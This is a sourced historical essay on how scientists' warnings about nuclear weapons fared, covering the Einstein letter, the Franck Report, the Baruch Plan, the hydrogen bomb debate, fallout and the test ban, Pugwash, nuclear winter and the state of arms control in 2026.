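Szilard addressed his next warning to the US government, in a letter to President Roosevelt that he prepared with help from Teller and Eugene Wigner. Albert Einstein signed it in August 1939. Einstein wrote that a chain reaction in uranium now seemed almost certain. He thought it conceivable, "though much less certain", that this would lead to extremely powerful bombs, and he hinted that Germany was already interested. He asked the administration to keep in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of uranium and help find money for experiments.

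Roosevelt received the letter in October and set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium. This was roughly what the scientists had asked for, but it was not a bomb programme. The committee was slow and poorly funded, and Ord estimates that the government spent about $15 million on the work over the next three years, less than a hundredth of what it spent in the three years after that.

British scientists did more than Einstein's letter to start the American bomb programme in earnest. In July 1941 a British committee reported that a uranium bomb was practical. Lyman Briggs, who ran the committee Roosevelt had set up after Einstein's letter, filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, eventually flew to America to find out why nobody had replied, and told Ernest Lawrence, an influential physicist at Berkeley, what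 the British had found. Lawrence and Oliphant then pressed the case in Washington, and a large programme followed. Grace likewise concludes that Briggs's committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration. Einstein's letter did help get the government involved, but it deserves much less credit than popular accounts give it.

The refugees wanted a bomb because they feared that Hitler would get one first. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, whose 1940 memorandum began the British programme, recommended building it as a counter-threat even if Britain never meant to attack with it. When Germany surrendered in May 1945, it had not even built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. The Americans then finished the bomb and used it against Japan, although the warning had been about Germany. Einstein told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known that the Germans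 would fail.

Ord defends the original decision. Germany had committed politically to nuclear research before the United States did, and it spent more on its V-2 rockets than the Manhattan Project cost, so nobody in 1939 could safely assume that Germany would fail. But the scientists had little say over the weapon they helped create. When Roosevelt took up the British report in 1941, he gave nuclear policy to a small political committee, and Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research, told the scientists to help build the bomb and leave policy alone.

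### Bohr sees Churchill and Roosevelt

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and joined the Allied atomic bomb project. He was the most famous living physicist after Einstein, and in 1944 he became one of very few scientists to meet privately with both leaders who controlled the bomb, Churchill in May and Roosevelt in August.

Bohr thought an arms race would follow if the United States and Britain presented Stalin with a finished weapon. He wanted them to tell the Soviet Union about the project before using the bomb and begin talks on international control. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that his memorandum to Roosevelt called for a complete exchange of information and some guarantee of common security, but did not explain how control would work. He offered no specifics on inspections, raw materials or existing factories.

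Churchill dismissed Bohr's idea. Roosevelt was friendlier, and Bohr left thinking he had made an impression. Ord writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt, but Zaidi and Dafoe think he had little effect, beyond leading Roosevelt to think that Bohr might be a security risk. Roosevelt was known for avoiding disagreement in person and raising his objections with confidants afterwards.

Later events suggest that Zaidi and Dafoe are right. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and agreed on a memorandum. In it they rejected the suggestion that they tell the world about the bomb to seek an international agreement. They wrote that they might use the bomb against Japan after mature consideration. They also ordered enquiries into Bohr to make sure that he leaked nothing to the Russians. Churchill wrote that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal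 crimes".

This is the clearest case of a warning that leaders heard and rejected. Ord thinks that, in hindsight, the plan would have done little harm, because Soviet spies had been sending Moscow details of the British work since 1941 and Stalin would have learned mostly what he already knew. Ord is less sure that it would have prevented the Cold War, or that it was a good idea given what people knew in 1944.

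Government insiders made a similar case that month. Bush and James Conant, a chemist who worked with him, told Secretary of War Henry Stimson that other countries could catch up within four years. They recommended sharing scientific information and setting up international inspections. Stimson responded by advising Roosevelt in December not to share atomic information with the Soviets unless they gave something substantial in return, such as a freer society at home. Zaidi and Dafoe say he completely misunderstood what the Soviets wanted.

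### The Franck Report

By the spring of 1945, scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago had finished most of their work on reactors and plutonium and had time to worry about the rest of the project. Szilard arranged to see Roosevelt, but the President died on 12 April, before they could meet. Harry Truman's staff sent Szilard to James Byrnes, who would soon become secretary of state. Szilard recalled Byrnes telling him that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars.

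A committee of seven Chicago scientists under James Franck, a Nobel laureate, then set out the case in writing. They dated their report 11 June 1945. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, began with three ways in which America might hope to stay safe without an international agreement:

- **Secrecy.** Scientists elsewhere already knew the basic facts. Russian physicists had understood them in 1940 and could retrace the American work within a few years.
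- **Control of uranium.** The Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land, and it would be rash to assume that it had no large deposits.
- **Staying ahead.** America could build more and better bombs than anyone else, but this would not protect its cities from a surprise attack. A rival that feared falling behind might even be tempted to strike first.

If these failed and there was no agreement, the only other protection the committee could think of was to scatter America's industry and city populations across the country. The committee knew how extreme that sounded and raised it to show how badly the country needed an agreement.

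The Franck Report argued that lack of trust would be the main obstacle to an international agreement on nuclear weapons, and that a surprise atomic attack on Japan would destroy trust. Other countries would struggle to trust one that had secretly built such a weapon, used it without warning, and then proposed to ban it. The report recommended first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. It didn't rule out using the bomb on Japan afterwards, if the United Nations and the American public approved, and perhaps after an ultimatum.

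The Franck Report also argued, though people often forget it, that if international control was unlikely, even a demonstration might be a mistake, because it would start the arms race while America had few bombs. In that case, it would be better to keep rivals guessing for several years and build up a lead. This fits poorly with the report's view that secrets don't last. The report admitted that leaks might start the race anyway, and that developing the weapon in secret would make other countries more suspicious.

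Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the Nuclear Museum, one of Stimson's aides misled Franck, and he did not get to see the secretary. Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago laboratory, left the report at Stimson's office with a covering note complaining that it overlooked the lives that using the bomb might save. Army censors later inked out parts of the text and changed "million" to "thousand" where the scientists had described the bomb as a million times more destructive than a rocket bomb.

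Stimson's Interim Committee, which advised on atomic policy, asked its scientific panel to look for a way to make Japan surrender without killing anyone. The panel, made up of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton, reported on 16 June that it could find no technical demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the panel also thought that military use might best further the cause of peace.

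The two groups of scientists disagreed about whether a demonstration would work, and they also judged it by different standards. Franck's group cared mainly about whether it would make other countries trust the United States, and the panel mainly about whether it would make Japan surrender. A test on a barren island could easily win other countries' trust without making Japan surrender. Teller came to share the panel's hope that destroying a city would show everyone how terrible the weapon was, while most of the atomic scientists feared that it would make using the weapon seem normal. Ord thinks that both effects are probably real and doesn't know which is stronger.

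The Franck Report came late in any case. On 1 June, ten days before the report's date, the Interim Committee had recommended using the bomb on Japan without warning, so the panel's answer confirmed a decision the committee had largely made.

### The Chicago poll and Szilard's petition

On 12 July Farrington Daniels, the director of the Chicago laboratory, asked his scientists how the United States should use the bomb. He gave 150 of them five choices:

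| Choice | Share | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Use the weapon in whatever way is militarily most effective | 15% | 23 |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 46% | 69 |
| Give an experimental demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 26% | 39 |
| Demonstrate the weapon publicly but do not use it in the war | 11% | 16 |
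| Keep the weapon secret and do not use it in the war | 2% | 3 |

How to read the result depends heavily on what "a military demonstration in Japan" means, which Daniels's wording didn't settle. If the phrase means dropping a bomb on a base or a thinly populated area, 83% of the scientists wanted some kind of demonstration before the United States used the weapon fully, but if it means bombing a city and then waiting, 61% accepted something close to what happened at Hiroshima. Compton told the army that the most popular choice was also his own preference, so the poll, which could have counted as a protest, reached the generals as something close to approval.

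Szilard's petition was less ambiguous. He and 69 other scientists on the project signed the final version on 17 July, the day after the first nuclear test. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. They also asked him to weigh the danger of starting an arms race.

Truman was then at the Potsdam conference in Germany. Szilard wanted to protect the signers from a charge of breaching security, so he sent the petition through official channels. Compton passed it to the army on 24 July. It got to General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, on the 25th, the same day that the army issued the order to bomb Japan. Groves kept it until 1 August and then sent it to Stimson's office, where it stayed. The bomb fell on Hiroshima five days later, and Truman almost certainly never saw the petition.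 (Ord writes that it went by way of Byrnes, who opposed it, but the papers that survive show the route through Groves.)

The petition mainly affected the people who signed it. Ord writes that Groves fired many of them and took action against Szilard. Groves had wanted to act against Szilard for years. According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, he drafted a letter in October 1942 proposing to intern Szilard as an "enemy alien" for the rest of the war, and in 1943 he insisted on keeping him under surveillance "despite the barrenness of the results".

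Officials kept the Franck Report and the petition from President Truman, so the government did ignore them at the highest level. Reading them might not have changed his mind, since the scientists whose advice he did receive had recommended using the bomb.

### The campaign after Hiroshima

After the war, the scientists could speak openly. They formed associations, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and set out to frighten the public into supporting international control. For the first time they also had a large and respectful audience, and Oppenheimer became a national hero.

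The atomic scientists' first fight was over who would run atomic energy in the United States. In October 1945 Congress took up the army-backed May-Johnson Bill, which would have given the military a strong role. Bush, Conant and Oppenheimer supported it, but most of the younger scientists opposed it. About thirty of them went to Washington that autumn, where they gave interviews, spoke in public and lobbied Congress. In August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which put the programme under a civilian commission.

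Civilian control of atomic energy was the scientists' clearest success, but the campaign for it hurt their work on international control. Zaidi and Dafoe cite the historian Barton Bernstein's judgement that in 1946 American scientists spent far more energy on civilian control than on examining the plans for international control. The two issues also became linked, because Republicans who sided with the military on the domestic bill tended to side with it against international control.

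Politicians got no clear guidance from the public. In polls in September 1945, about 70% of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought other countries would soon have it anyway. Scientists kept explaining, with little success, that there was no single secret to steal, because the basic science was public and the hard part was industrial. When news of Soviet atomic spies broke in February 1946, support for international control fell sharply.

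### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan

Even so, the scientists' ideas came close to becoming official policy. In January 1946 Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy at the State Department, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power authority. Most of its advisers had no technical training and knew very little about atomic energy, so Oppenheimer taught them and drafted much of the plan. The committee finished its *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) in March.

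The advisers believed that inspection alone would not work. If countries could run their own uranium mines and enrichment plants for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to prove that none had a military purpose, which might be impossible until it was too late. So they proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would own the world's uranium and carry out every dangerous activity. Any country running its own mine or enrichment plant would be breaking the rules, whatever its stated intentions. The Authority would spread its plants among countries so that no single country would have them all if the system collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages.

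One technical weakness of the plan was its reliance on "denaturing", which meant mixing nuclear fuel with another isotope that would spoil it for bombs. The advisers counted on this to leave ordinary power stations in national hands, but admitted that a determined country might be able to reverse the process. Other scientists and Groves attacked the idea as soon as the report came out, and it never proved workable. The plan also did not specify whether the Authority would destroy America's existing bombs or keep them.

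Truman then asked Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to the United Nations. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. He kept its basic idea but left mining and refining to private companies. He added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. His plan would begin with a survey of Soviet uranium, before the United States gave up anything comparable.

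Baruch introduced the plan on 14 June 1946 by saying, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order. Every country would ban atomic weapons, destroy its stocks within three months, and punish violations under its own laws. Only the United States had any atomic weapons at the time. Gromyko also insisted on keeping the veto. In the final vote in December, ten countries supported the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to stop it.

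### Why international control failed

Some people blame Baruch for the failure of the talks on international control of atomic energy. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained in 1946 that the Soviets could bargain only with what America didn't know about their research and their uranium, and that "we are in effect asking her to reveal her only two cards immediately". He and other critics also thought the fight over the veto was pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could decide whether to go to war regardless of any vote in the Security Council. By telling the American public how much the veto mattered, Baruch made it hard for himself to compromise.

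A second explanation is that the Americans never meant to give up the bomb. Baruch and his team were satisfied with no deal because they thought the United States would then dominate atomic weapons for decades. Groves usually told people that the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 the administration was continuing the talks only for propaganda. Historians disagree about the original intention. The foreword to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's 1972 study, *The Baruch Plan*, calls the plan "an early, serious attempt" at control, while at least one later historian has argued that Baruch designed it as propaganda.

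The third explanation is Stalin, who committed himself fully to building a bomb after August 1945 and didn't want foreign inspectors in his country. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. If so, a better American offer would have failed too. Gromyko's testimony is late, but it fits what historians know about the Soviet programme.

Zaidi and Dafoe think any of several causes would have been enough to make international control fail, and they add a deeper one. An inspection system strong enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed so much of the Soviet Union that Stalin would have seen it as a mortal threat. The order of steps was also a problem, because whichever side moved first would be vulnerable if the other backed out. More skilful diplomacy could not have removed either difficulty. Zaidi and Dafoe list some conditions under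 which control might have worked, such as two countries of roughly equal strength or leaders much more worried about an arms race, but the situation in 1946 was very different.

This seems the best reading of the evidence. Baruch made a bad position worse, but Wallace was complaining about one version of a problem that every plan had. Bohr proposed beginning talks in 1944, when the Soviets were still allies and Stalin had yet to see what the bomb could do. Nobody tried that, so the failure of 1946 doesn't show that Bohr was wrong.

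The scientists had argued for international control to prevent an arms race. But by late 1946 the United States was using the negotiations to show that Moscow was unreasonable, and the Soviets were using them to embarrass Washington and learn about the American programme. In 1947 Oppenheimer, who had drafted much of the original plan, asked the new American delegate to withdraw from the talks.

### Access, timing and secrecy

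Access explains some of these outcomes. A letter reached Roosevelt because it carried Einstein's name, while Franck could not get past an aide. But access was not enough for Bohr, who met both Roosevelt and Churchill and achieved nothing, or for Bush and Conant, who could write to Stimson whenever they liked. What the scientists asked for seems to matter more. Roosevelt agreed to look into a weapon that might make the country stronger, but he and Churchill refused to share one they already expected to have. Congress could grant civilian control by taking power from the army, without giving anything to the Soviets. This pattern is plausible but not established, since there are only a few cases, all from one country and one decade.

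The warnings of 1939 and 1945 suffered most from coming too late. If Szilard's first letter to Joliot had contained the definite plan that Weisskopf cabled eight weeks later, the French would have had it before they published anything. In 1945 the Chicago scientists wrote their report after the Interim Committee had made its recommendation. But Bohr's warning failed too, although he gave it more than a year before the bomb was ready.

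Secrecy also limited who could think about the problem. Truman knew next to nothing about the bomb when he became president, after almost three months as vice-president. Zaidi and Dafoe find that serious work on international control began only after Hiroshima, when people outside the project learned that the bomb existed. Within the project, Groves's rules kept Bush, Conant and Szilard from openly challenging his prediction of a long American monopoly. The rules also kept outsiders from checking the calculation that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Secrecy hampered military planning too. One plan from January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, when the country had about seven at the end of that year.

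In 1939 Szilard argued harder than any other physicist for keeping fission research secret. He wanted scientists to run the secrecy themselves, with the free countries sharing results. The army took over the secrecy and ended the sharing, and by 1945 its rules prevented him from taking his warnings to the public.

The scientists' warnings faced much smaller obstacles by 1946. Scientists were helping to write American policy, the bomb was public knowledge, and the first Soviet test was still three years away. International control failed anyway, because neither the American nor the Soviet government trusted the other enough to make the first concession.

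## What scientists contributed to nuclear arms control after 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, long before Groves had thought it could. Over the next four decades the two superpowers built tens of thousands of warheads, but they also agreed to ban testing above ground in 1963, cap missile defences in 1972, and make large cuts from 1987 onwards. Scientists had warned of catastrophe before each of these agreements, but many other changes in those years may also have contributed to them. Warnings also failed. In 1949 some of the best-placed scientists in America gave about the gravest warning they could and lost the argument.

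### The advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb, which physicists then called the "Super", uses an atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The deuterium nuclei fuse instead of splitting and release far more energy. Deuterium is cheap and designers can keep adding it, so the size of the explosion has no natural upper limit.

After the Soviet atomic test in 1949, Senator Brien McMahon and Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. The Commission consulted its General Advisory Committee of scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, and eight of the nine members met in Washington on 29 and 30 October. Their report gave a concerted effort a "better than even chance" of producing the weapon within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949). They expected it to be hundreds of times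 as powerful as existing bombs and to wreck hundreds of square miles. None of them would endorse a high-priority programme, but they disagreed about what to do instead.

- **The majority**, Oppenheimer, Conant and four others, wanted the United States to give up the weapon unconditionally. If the Soviets built one and used it, America could retaliate just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. Restraint would also set an example to the world.
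- **The minority**, Fermi and Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. Nobody could develop the weapon without testing it, and other countries could probably detect a test from outside, so the pledge might work without inspectors.

Both groups used language similar to the 2023 extinction statement's. The majority saw an intolerable "threat to the future of the human race", and Fermi and Rabi saw "a danger to humanity as a whole". Neither group described how the weapon would kill everyone, though the majority worried about radioactivity spreading around the globe. They did not oppose nuclear weapons in general, and the same report recommended expanding production of bomb material and developing atomic bombs for the battlefield.

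*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) finds serious gaps in the advisers' case. Fermi and Rabi's condition implied that America would need the Super if the Soviets built one. The majority thought it would not, and neither group answered the other. The committee had also supported slow research on the Super since 1947 and did not explain why it now wanted no research at all. Several members had changed their minds more than once. Fermi, for example, had recommended research on the weapon in 1944, opposed it in late 1945 and supported it again from 1947.

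Supporters of the hydrogen bomb had arguments that were hard to dismiss. Senator McMahon asked Truman what the moral difference was between one hydrogen bomb that scorched 1,000 square miles and 143 atomic bombs that did the same. The Joint Chiefs of Staff said it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not. The Atomic Energy Commission voted three to two against building it.

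Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman Library, 31 January 1950), he said only that he had told the Commission to "continue its work" on all atomic weapons. According to The New York Review of Books, he secretly ordered an all-out effort in March. Gordon Arneson, an aide to Secretary of State Acheson, later recalled that Truman asked his advisers whether the Russians could build the bomb, and that their answer settled the matter for him. Galison and Bernstein conclude that neither camp of scientists swayed Truman or Acheson.

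The advisers had access, opposed the weapon almost unanimously, and gave their warning before anyone knew how to build it. Their warning still failed, which suggests that poor access and timing don't fully explain why earlier warnings had failed. The advisers were asking the president to forgo a weapon that his rival might get, much as Bohr had asked Roosevelt to share one.

American restraint alone would probably not have stopped the Soviets, who had already put a group of physicists to work on a hydrogen bomb in June 1948, according to sakharov.space, a site about the physicist Andrei Sakharov. Fermi and Rabi's pledge was more likely to work because it did not rely on trust, but nobody offered it to Moscow. Herbert York, a physicist who had run one of the American weapons laboratories, argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that the committee had been basically correct, since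 its advice would have carried little risk for the United States. Fermi and Rabi had both worked on the American bomb by the time the United States exploded its first full-scale device in November 1952 and the Soviets tested a smaller one nine months later.

### What dissent cost Oppenheimer

Strauss became chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission in 1953. That December the Commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance, which he needed to see secret documents or advise on weapons. A three-man board heard the case in the spring of 1954 and voted two to one against restoring the clearance.

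Time's *A Matter of Character* (1954) reports that the board examined Oppenheimer's old Communist friendships but also found his conduct on the hydrogen bomb "sufficiently disturbing to raise a doubt". Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reports that when the Commission's lawyer confronted him with the line that a super bomb should never be produced, Oppenheimer conceded that this line opposed the whole programme. The board complained that he "may have departed his role as scientific adviser" to influence decisions that were not purely technical. Other scientists had good reason to find this alarming, because nearly every warning since 1939 had gone beyond technical advice.

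In its final decision on 29 June, the Atomic Energy Commission (1954) denied that Oppenheimer's opinions in the 1949 debate had mattered to the Commission or the board. This is hard to reconcile with what the board wrote. The Commission cited defects of character and continuing association with Communists, and it gave six examples of dishonesty. One concerned the 1949 debate. Oppenheimer had testified that his committee was "surprisingly unanimous", although he had received a letter from the absent member, Glenn Seaborg, who could not bring himself to oppose the weapon.

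The rest of the case had some basis in fact. Oppenheimer admitted under oath that in 1943 he had told an intelligence officer a false story about a Soviet attempt to get information from him. But the Commission already had much of this material on file when it cleared him in 1947, though the hearing brought out more. It seems unlikely that anyone would have reopened the file if he had supported the hydrogen bomb. Ward Evans, the board member who voted for him, wrote that Oppenheimer "did not hinder the development of the H-bomb", according to Time.

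Aftergood (2006), in *FAS Statement on Personnel Security (1954)*, says the Oppenheimer case "sent shock waves through the scientific community". If the man who had led the work on the bomb could be judged a security risk, so could anyone else. In 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the US energy secretary annulled the decision. Many of the scientists who led the next campaign worked at universities and had no security clearance that could be revoked.

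### Fallout and the 1963 test ban

On 1 March 1954, six weeks before Oppenheimer's hearing began, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The test was code-named Castle Bravo. Its designers expected an explosion equal to about 6 million tonnes of TNT, but the yield was 15 million, roughly a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Radioactive debris fell on people living in the Marshall Islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 crew members fell ill, and the radio operator died that September. More than 30 million people in Japan signed petitions against the bomb.

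The philosopher Bertrand Russell released the Russell-Einstein Manifesto in London on 9 July 1955. Einstein had signed it shortly before he died that April. The eleven signers included Joliot, who had turned down Szilard's plan for secrecy in 1939, and the American chemist Linus Pauling. They warned that a war with many hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and admitted that nobody knew how far the lethal radioactive particles would spread. They asked governments to recognise that they could no longer settle disputes by war.

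The Russell-Einstein Manifesto of 1955 warned that nuclear war could end the human race and called on governments to renounce war, which none was likely to do. Its main practical result was the Pugwash Conferences, a series of meetings on arms control that began in 1957.

In 1957 Pauling began his own petition with a narrower aim, an international agreement to stop nuclear tests. In January 1958 he gave the United Nations the signatures of more than 9,000 scientists from over 40 countries. He argued that every test added to the radiation reaching people everywhere and would cause cancers and birth defects. A Senate subcommittee summoned him in 1960 and demanded to know who had helped him collect the names, but he refused to say.

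Much of the argument was about strontium-90, a radioactive product of fission that the body treats much like calcium. It fell on grass that cows ate, children drank the milk, and the strontium settled in their growing bones and teeth. From 1958 a group of scientists and residents in St. Louis collected children's baby teeth and measured the strontium-90 in them. Their first results, published in 1961, showed levels rising through the early 1950s as testing increased. The survey eventually gathered about 320,000 teeth and found roughly fifty times as much strontium-90 in children born in 1963 as in those born in 1950.

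Teller and other defenders of testing replied that the added risk to any one person was tiny. They were right, but a tiny risk to everyone can still mean many deaths. If, for illustration, fallout gave each of the world's three billion people an added 1 in 100,000 chance of fatal cancer, 30,000 people would die. The two sides could therefore agree on the risk from radiation and still disagree about whether the tests were worth it.

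President Kennedy sided with the campaigners in this argument. He told Americans in July 1963 that the number of children harmed might seem small to some people, but that "the loss of even one human life" should concern everyone. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had just agreed on, prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The governments left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections.

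The terms of the 1963 test ban treaty are good evidence that concern about fallout helped bring it about. The treaty stopped most of the tests that put strontium into milk but did little to slow the arms race. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground. A treaty driven by fear of extinction would probably have banned underground tests too, because countries can use them to develop new bombs.

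Fallout explains the timing less well. The Americans and British had offered Moscow much the same partial ban in 1959 and again in August 1962, and Khrushchev rejected it both times. Two months after the second offer, the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted to reduce tensions afterwards, and Khrushchev, who was also falling out with China, accepted a partial ban in the summer of 1963. The historian Lawrence Wittner, in *Resisting the Bomb* (1997), gives the protest movement much of the credit for pushing governments towards a ban. His account fits the American and British offers better than Khrushchev's change of mind.

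The campaigners helped persuade Western leaders to want a test ban, and the crisis helped make it possible. They could measure the harm in children's teeth while it was happening, an advantage that people who warn about extinction don't have. The committee announced Pauling's 1962 Nobel Peace Prize on 10 October 1963, the day the treaty took effect.

### Pugwash and the limits on missile defence

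The conferences that the Russell-Einstein Manifesto had called for began in July 1957 in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the first one, which 22 scientists attended, three of them from the Soviet Union. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the Manhattan Project in 1944, ran the organisation for many years. Participants attended as individuals and met in private, although the Soviet scientists needed official permission to go and reported back afterwards. Critics in the West therefore saw Pugwash as a channel for propaganda, but it also gave Western scientists a rare way to reach people who advised the Soviet government.

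Historians have made the largest claims for Pugwash over anti-ballistic missiles, which are meant to shoot down incoming warheads. A defence against nuclear attack sounds harmless, and Soviet officials thought it was. The argument against it takes a few steps:

1. Each side relies on its ability to retaliate to keep the other from attacking.
2. If one side builds a defence that can stop 500 missiles, the other needs 500 more missiles to do the same damage as before.
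3. The defence would work best against a weakened retaliation. A country with good defences might therefore be tempted to strike first, destroy most of its enemy's missiles on the ground and shoot down the rest.
4. The enemy knows this too, so in a crisis each side has more reason to fire early.

Two American physicists, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, argued at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964 that limits on missile defences would help to curb the race in offensive weapons and lower the risk of war. Most of the Soviet participants rejected the argument, but a smaller group of American and Soviet scientists kept discussing it over the following years. In May 1972 Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two sites with 100 interceptors apiece. Its preamble gives essentially the same reasoning that Ruina and Gell-Mann had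 presented.

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues for the scientists' influence in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), using Soviet documents, memoirs and interviews. He argues that power in the Soviet Union was so concentrated that outsiders struggled to get an idea to the top, but that one that got there could change policy quickly. Soviet physicists who attended the meetings had access to the leadership.

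The Soviet change of mind on missile defence may have had causes other than Pugwash. When the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin met President Johnson in June 1967, three years after the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, he still insisted that defensive weapons were moral. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, made the opposite case to him in person, so Soviet leaders did not need Pugwash to hear it. That September the United States announced a missile defence of its own, so Moscow faced a race it might lose. Both countries were also learning that interceptors worked badly, especially against missiles carrying several warheads each.

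American politics also mattered. In 1968 Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, physicists with long experience of weapons work, explained publicly how an attacker could fool the planned missile defence system with decoys. Some of the angriest opposition came from suburbs near Chicago, Seattle and Boston, where people learned that the army planned to put nuclear-armed interceptors close to their homes. As with fallout, the nearby danger drew in people who had taken little interest in nuclear strategy. Nixon moved the planned sites away from the cities, but his programme still survived in the Senate by only one vote in 1969.

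The meetings probably helped Soviet experts understand an argument they had first found absurd, and made it easier to defend once their government had other reasons to want a treaty. It is much harder to show that the treaty depended on the meetings. Pugwash and Rotblat shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The United States left the treaty in 2002.

### Nuclear winter

For most of the Cold War, people who said that nuclear war could end humanity were thinking of radioactivity. In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that smoke might also be a danger. Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues worked out the consequences of the smoke in *Nuclear Winter*, published in *Science* in December 1983.

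In their account, burning buildings, oil and plastics produce black soot, which shades the ground and cools it. The soot also absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it. The warm air rises and carries the soot above the clouds, whose rain would otherwise wash it out within days or weeks. In their main case, a war using about 5,000 megatons, inland temperatures fell to between −15 and −25 °C and stayed below freezing for months. They thought even 100 megatons dropped on cities could have severe effects.

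In a companion article, Paul Ehrlich and colleagues considered what this would do to living things and wrote that they could not exclude the extinction of the human species. Sagan had already announced the findings at a public conference and in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper magazine, nearly two months before *Science* published them. His critics thought this looked political. He also proposed cutting arsenals below the level at which a war could trigger the effect.

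The 1983 model treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column and left out winds, seasons and the heat stored in the oceans. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model that included them, and reported in *Nuclear Winter Reappraised* (1986) that the cooling would be much milder, closer to an early autumn than a deep winter. They gave the original apocalyptic conclusions a "vanishingly low level of probability". But they still saw a danger of famine, because even a fairly small drop in summer temperatures can ruin harvests.

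Governments used the nuclear winter research to support their own policies. The Pentagon told Congress in 1985 that the effect was possible but uncertain, and that it strengthened the case for deterrence and for Reagan's planned missile defence. Reagan said in an interview that year that many reputable scientists thought a nuclear war would have no winner. In Moscow, Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov ran their own climate model and also found severe cooling. Soviet officials publicised the results abroad, which helped the campaign against American missiles, while the Soviet arsenal kept growing.

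The best evidence that nuclear winter research changed policy comes from Mikhail Gorbachev, who said in 2000 that the Russian and American models had been "a great stimulus" to act. He and Reagan signed a treaty in 1987 that eliminated a class of missiles, and in 1991 he and President Bush agreed to cut long-range weapons. The world's arsenals have since shrunk from about 70,000 warheads to roughly 12,000. Gorbachev's account deserves some weight because he made the decisions. But he gave it long afterwards, it reflects well on him, and he had other pressing reasons to disarm, including a failing economy and the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Reagan had also disliked nuclear weapons since well before the research was published in 1983.

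Scientists still disagree about how much a nuclear war would cool the climate. Since 2007 Alan Robock, Stenchikov and others have run the old scenarios on modern climate models. They find that a war between the United States and Russia that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere would cause years of cooling nearly as severe as the 1983 estimate. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the resulting famine could kill more than five billion people, which would be the worst catastrophe in history but not extinction. A group at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, found in 2018 that after a smaller war between India and Pakistan, most of the soot would stay too low to affect the climate much.

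These groups disagree mainly about how much of a modern city would burn, how much soot the fires would make and how high it would rise. Congress asked the US National Academies to review the matter, and their committee published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* in 2025. The committee found that a large war could severely damage the climate and food supplies, but that major uncertainties remain at each step, including the fires. It recommended that research groups run the same scenarios through different models and compare the results.

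### Arms control in 2026

Many of the limits that followed these campaigns have ended. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, held each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads until it expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake agreement to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Russia had offered to keep the main limits, but the United States wanted a better deal that included China. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have started "yesterday" (Dave DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

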